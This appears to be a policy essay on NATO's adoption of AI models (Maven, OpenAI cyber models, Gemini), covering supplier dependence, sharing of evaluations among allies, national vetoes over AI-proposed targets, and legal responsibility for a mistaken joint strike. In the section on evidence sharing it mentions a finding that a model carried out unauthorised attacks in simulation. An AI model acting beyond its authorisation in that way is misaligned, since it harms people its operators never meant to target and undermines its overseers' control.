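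NATO tested the platform during the preceding year, including in several exercises. In one, Steadfast Deterrence 2026, the software automated the exercise script and the opposing force's responses, according to the Joint Warfare Centre's *NATO Maven Smart System Achieves Full Technical Operational Capability* (2026). Such testing gives a headquarters useful experience but little evidence about how often a model identifies the wrong target. Janes quotes Vice Admiral Morley as saying NATO is "at the foothills of understanding" what the system can do.

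The platform's uses are also multiplying. According to AFCEA's *NATO Task Force Maven Is a Good Thing, Says Program Director* (2026), users had built fewer than 50 applications on it before the final accreditation, and David expected hundreds of people to be building more by the end of the year. An application that an Italian officer builds to track supplies may later help a Polish officer choose targets. NATO's public statements do not make clear who would have to approve that change or whether Poland's lawyers would hear about it.

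### The models NATO uses

At their July 2026 summit, NATO's leaders announced in *The Ankara Summit Declaration* (2026) that they were "adopting powerful AI models". Public information about which models is scattered across statements by NATO and its suppliers.

NATO's Maven supports models from the French company Mistral and the American company Meta, with more planned. "Supports" may mean only that staff can connect these models to Maven. The Joint Warfare Centre does not describe what the models are used for or any evaluation of their abilities or safety.

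OpenAI's presence is better documented. In November 2026 it announced that NCIA was giving NATO's core institutions access to OpenAI's cybersecurity models through Daybreak, a programme for vetted defenders. Help Net Security's *NATO’s AI cyber defense work hits up to 300 billion OpenAI tokens* (2026) reports that NATO has used up to 300 billion tokens in a month, tokens being the small units of text that a model processes. The figure shows heavy use, but it doesn't measure how many weaknesses NATO has found.

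Google may be a fourth source of models. Google Cloud (2025) announced a contract for an isolated cloud at NATO's analysis and training centre in Poland. Breaking Defense notes that this type of cloud includes Google's Gemini models, though that does not prove the centre uses them.

| Where | Models | Published terms | Published evaluation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Maven on NATO's classified network | Mistral and Meta models supported | NATO controls its data and updates | Security accreditation and exercises |
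| Cyber defence through Daybreak | OpenAI's cybersecurity models, not named individually | Authorised defensive work by vetted users | None specific to NATO |
| Isolated cloud in Poland | Gemini available | Sovereign control of data | None specific to NATO |

OpenAI has also discussed a contract for NATO's unclassified networks, as Reuters' *OpenAI looking at contract with NATO, source says* (2026) reported in March. It is unclear whether the two sides signed one. Yeni Şafak's *OpenAI gives NATO access to advanced cyber defense models* reports that the company is "fully committed" to NATO's principles for responsible AI, but that public commitment may not be a contract term.

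The limits American companies negotiated with the Pentagon do not necessarily protect allies. OpenAI's limit on domestic surveillance covers "U.S. citizens and subjects", as quoted in Techzine's *After Pentagon deal, OpenAI sets its sights on NATO*, and Anthropic's also concerned Americans. Neither limit protects a German whose phone records pass through a shared system, so Germany would have to negotiate its own limit or rely on its own law.

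### When an ally cannot see the evidence

Suppose the American government tests a new model under Executive Order 14409 and finds no serious problem. The benchmark is classified and the testing framework is unpublished, so Norway may learn only that the model passed. It can trust the American result, repeat the tests or wait. Trusting the result takes the least effort and may be reasonable for office work. But if the model will propose targets, Norway's commander would be approving that use without knowing what the evaluators had tested.

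Having 32 evaluators repeat every test would be wasteful, and many members lack the staff. Sharing the full results is also difficult, because states normally pass on another state's intelligence only with its consent. A British tester who used American intelligence to design a test might not be free to explain a failure to a Norwegian colleague.

Allies could still share much of the useful evidence. An ally needs to know which version of a model the evaluator tested, for which task, with which safeguards, and how often the model failed. An evaluator can report the error rate for identifying vehicles in towns without revealing the source of the images. For example, if the OpenAI models that NATO uses include GPT-6 Astra, every member can read the British AI Security Institute's findings about the model's unauthorised attacks in simulation, and can keep the model off live networks until NATO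 has tested its own controls.

Allies can also gather evidence themselves. The EU's cybersecurity agency, ENISA, and the EU's computer emergency team used several frontier models to review 27 software projects. Help Net Security reports that the projects' maintainers assessed 88 potential flaws and confirmed 95% of them. The result is more convincing because the maintainers had no obvious interest in making the models look good. But it does not show how many flaws the models missed. A proposed military target is also harder to confirm than a software flaw, because a maintainer can reproduce the flaw on a test machine.

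European law fills little of this gap. The EU's AI Act of 2024, which applies in 23 NATO members, excludes AI systems used exclusively for military, defence or national security purposes, whoever operates them. According to its preamble, this is because national security is each state's own responsibility and international law is the better framework for military AI.

Despite the exclusion, a company that sells a general-purpose model to the European public must still document it, and must assess and reduce systemic risks if the model is among the most capable. A European army that uses the same model benefits indirectly from this work. But the evidence goes largely to the EU's AI Office, which has no duty to pass it to defence ministries, and the assessments were not designed to test the model's use in choosing targets.

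### When the supplier's government intervenes

An ally may lose a model it is satisfied with because of a decision in the supplier's home country. NATO's answer to this risk is that it has "full sovereignty" over Maven. In AFCEA's *NATO’s ‘Digital Lethality Branch’ Breaks Records in Drive for Alliance-Wide Interoperability*, David says that NATO owns the data, keeps it on its own servers and controls all updates. Fiona Bradley of Palantir adds that NATO personnel operate the software.

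This would make it hard for Washington to switch the platform off from outside. NATO would still need Palantir for repairs and new features, and an American order could stop those. How exposed a model is to such an order depends on how NATO gets it. A copy of a model with public weights keeps working on NATO's servers, whereas access to a service run by its developer can end the same day. An allied headquarters that depended on Anthropic's Fable 5 in June 2026, when the Commerce Department barred foreign nationals from it, would have had almost no time to arrange a replacement.

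The American government could also use the Defense Production Act to make a supplier fill its orders before an ally's, or to try to force a change in a model's safeguards. NATO's control over updates would let it keep an older version of Maven's models while it tested the changed one. That is harder with a service whose supplier decides which version customers receive.

The American exclusion of Anthropic is a milder case. The order governs American defence contracts and has no legal force over what France or Canada buys. *US Marine Corps will not be using Claude AI LLMs as part* (Rozouvan and Barton, 2026) reports that a Marine Corps colonel confirmed in March 2026 that the Marines would not use Claude in their version of Maven. No public evidence shows that NATO's version used Claude before the exclusion, or that NATO changed its choice of models because of it.

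The exclusion could still affect allies through joint work. A European manufacturer with a Pentagon contract would presumably have to keep Claude out of its work on that contract even if its own government approved the model. American and European planners might also use different models for the same operation and get different assessments of the same target. Comparing those assessments could expose an error.

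Allies deciding whether to follow such an exclusion have good reason to take it seriously, because the United States may have intelligence about the supplier that it can't share. In Anthropic's case, however, litigation made the grounds public, and they mainly concerned the company's terms and what its models might refuse to do. An ally that wanted the same two limits might consider them a reason to buy from Anthropic.

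Several members already worry about dependence on American suppliers. The Dutch House of Representatives has called for an alternative to Palantir within two years, and France tested its own command system, Arcadia, during a NATO exercise. General Patrick Justel, deputy chief of the French army staff, questioned whether France should "adopt Maven blindly". However, Techzine judged in March that Mistral, the only real European option, did not match the leading American models. Sharing data was also a main reason for buying Maven together, and separate national systems would make it harder.

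### When one member refuses

Members have refused parts of joint operations before. During NATO's 2011 campaign in Libya, Dutch fighters patrolled the no-fly zone but did not bomb ground targets. Germany, which opposed the intervention, withdrew its crew members from the alliance's jointly owned AWACS radar aircraft in the Mediterranean. It then sent AWACS crews to Afghanistan, relieving its allies there.

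In 2008 Germany's Constitutional Court ruled that the government should have sought parliament's approval before German crews flew in AWACS aircraft over Turkey during the Iraq war. These aircraft collect and pass on information and carry no bombs. By similar reasoning, an alliance member might need national authorisation for its staff to operate a model that proposes targets, even if another country's pilots carry out every strike.

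In NATO air operations, some members post an officer called a red-card holder, who can keep their aircraft out of a particular attack. The officer would need to know that a model had proposed the target, which model, and what evidence it had used. Otherwise a member that bans AI-nominated targets could attack one without realising it.

Software can enforce some national limits automatically. Lieutenant Colonel Ash Lubecke, the task force's head of AI, told AFCEA that if a country marks an image "not for targeting", a tag can stop it from appearing in NATO's targeting workflows. This is safer than relying on an officer to remember the restriction. But a language model may combine the image with ten other reports and write a summary. Unless that new document inherits the tag, the restricted information could still reach the targeting staff.

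Speed limits a member's ability to refuse a target more than the choice of software does. Lubecke wants machines to communicate directly, with humans stepping in only "when they have to" but still able to change the outcome. An officer who spent ten minutes on each target could check 72 in a twelve-hour shift, far fewer than the 1,000 or more that American forces hit on the first day of the Iran war. A member that wants a real veto would have to post many more officers or restrict in advance the types of target its forces may attack.

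Under the simplest fallback rule, a member that refuses a disputed use withdraws its forces, staff and data from that use, but the other members can continue. NATO should rehearse the operation without the refusing member's contribution, since a single country may supply most of the analysts who understand the model. The rule needs an exception for safety. If a member refuses because it has found, for example, that the model confuses clinics with barracks, the commander should pause that use for everyone until an evaluator has checked the claim.

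### Who is responsible for a joint strike

Suppose NATO staff run a model that proposes a building as a target, using a satellite image supplied by one member state. A pilot from another member state bombs the building, which turns out to be a clinic. NATO, the pilot's state and the state that supplied the image could each bear some responsibility if the attack broke the law of war.

The UN's International Law Commission, a body of legal experts, drafted articles on the responsibility of states in 2001 and of international organisations in 2011. Neither set is a treaty, though courts often rely on the first. Under the 2001 articles, a state is responsible for the conduct of its armed forces. Under Article 7 of the 2011 articles, an organisation is responsible for the conduct of forces that a state has placed at its disposal if the organisation has "effective control" over that conduct. An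 organisation is also responsible for the conduct of its own staff, so NATO could be responsible for the carelessness of an analyst at its headquarters.

The European Court of Human Rights used a different test in *Behrami* (2007). In March 2000, boys in Kosovo found unexploded cluster bombs from NATO's 1999 air campaign. One exploded, killing Gadaf Behrami and severely injuring his brother. Their father sued France, whose troops led the NATO force in the area and had not cleared or marked the site. The court held that mine clearance was the responsibility of the UN mission. In a related detention case decided at the same time, it attributed the NATO force's conduct to the UN because the Security Council had kept "ultimate authority and control". The court had no jurisdiction over the UN, so it dismissed both cases.

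"Ultimate authority" is a poor test for assigning responsibility when a targeting model is used. It assigns responsibility to the council that authorised the operation, although the people who could have checked the building were at the headquarters or in the pilot's chain of command. The International Law Commission preferred a test of effective control. In 2013 the Dutch Supreme Court followed that approach and held the Netherlands responsible for the deaths of men whom Dutch peacekeepers had expelled from their compound at Srebrenica, even though the peacekeepers were serving under the UN. The court also accepted that a state and an organisation can both be responsible for the same conduct.

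On that approach, the pilot's state would probably be responsible for the strike on the clinic, especially if its red-card holder could have stopped it. NATO could share responsibility if its commander controlled the timing and choice of target so closely that the national officers only passed on orders. A member's vote to buy the software would not normally make that member responsible for the strike.

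The state that supplied the image is harder to hold responsible. Under Article 16 of the 2001 articles, a state that helps another commit a wrongful act is responsible if it knew the circumstances and the act would also have been wrongful for it. The Commission's commentary adds that the state must have meant to assist the wrongful act, though some lawyers dispute this. An honest mistake about an old image would therefore rarely make the state responsible. It would be much easier to hold responsible if its analysts knew that the building had become a clinic and let NATO keep using the image. The knowledge requirement also gives members a reason to avoid asking what NATO does with their data, which is another reason to record that use automatically.

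In practice, the state whose forces acted may pay compensation, regardless of the legal theory. During NATO's 1999 campaign, an American bomber struck the Chinese embassy in Belgrade, killing three people, because the Central Intelligence Agency had relied on outdated maps. The United States, not NATO, paid $4.5 million to the families and the injured and later agreed to pay $28 million for the building. That case was relatively simple because one country had both chosen the target and dropped the bombs.

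Where several countries contributed, the families would struggle to prove which one did what, and NATO itself is largely immune from lawsuits in its members' courts. Members could spare families the need to prove this by agreeing beforehand that one state will pay and then recover shares from the others. NATO's 1951 agreement on visiting forces already provides for something similar in peacetime. The host country settles claims from people injured by foreign troops on duty, and the troops' own state usually repays 75% if it alone was responsible.
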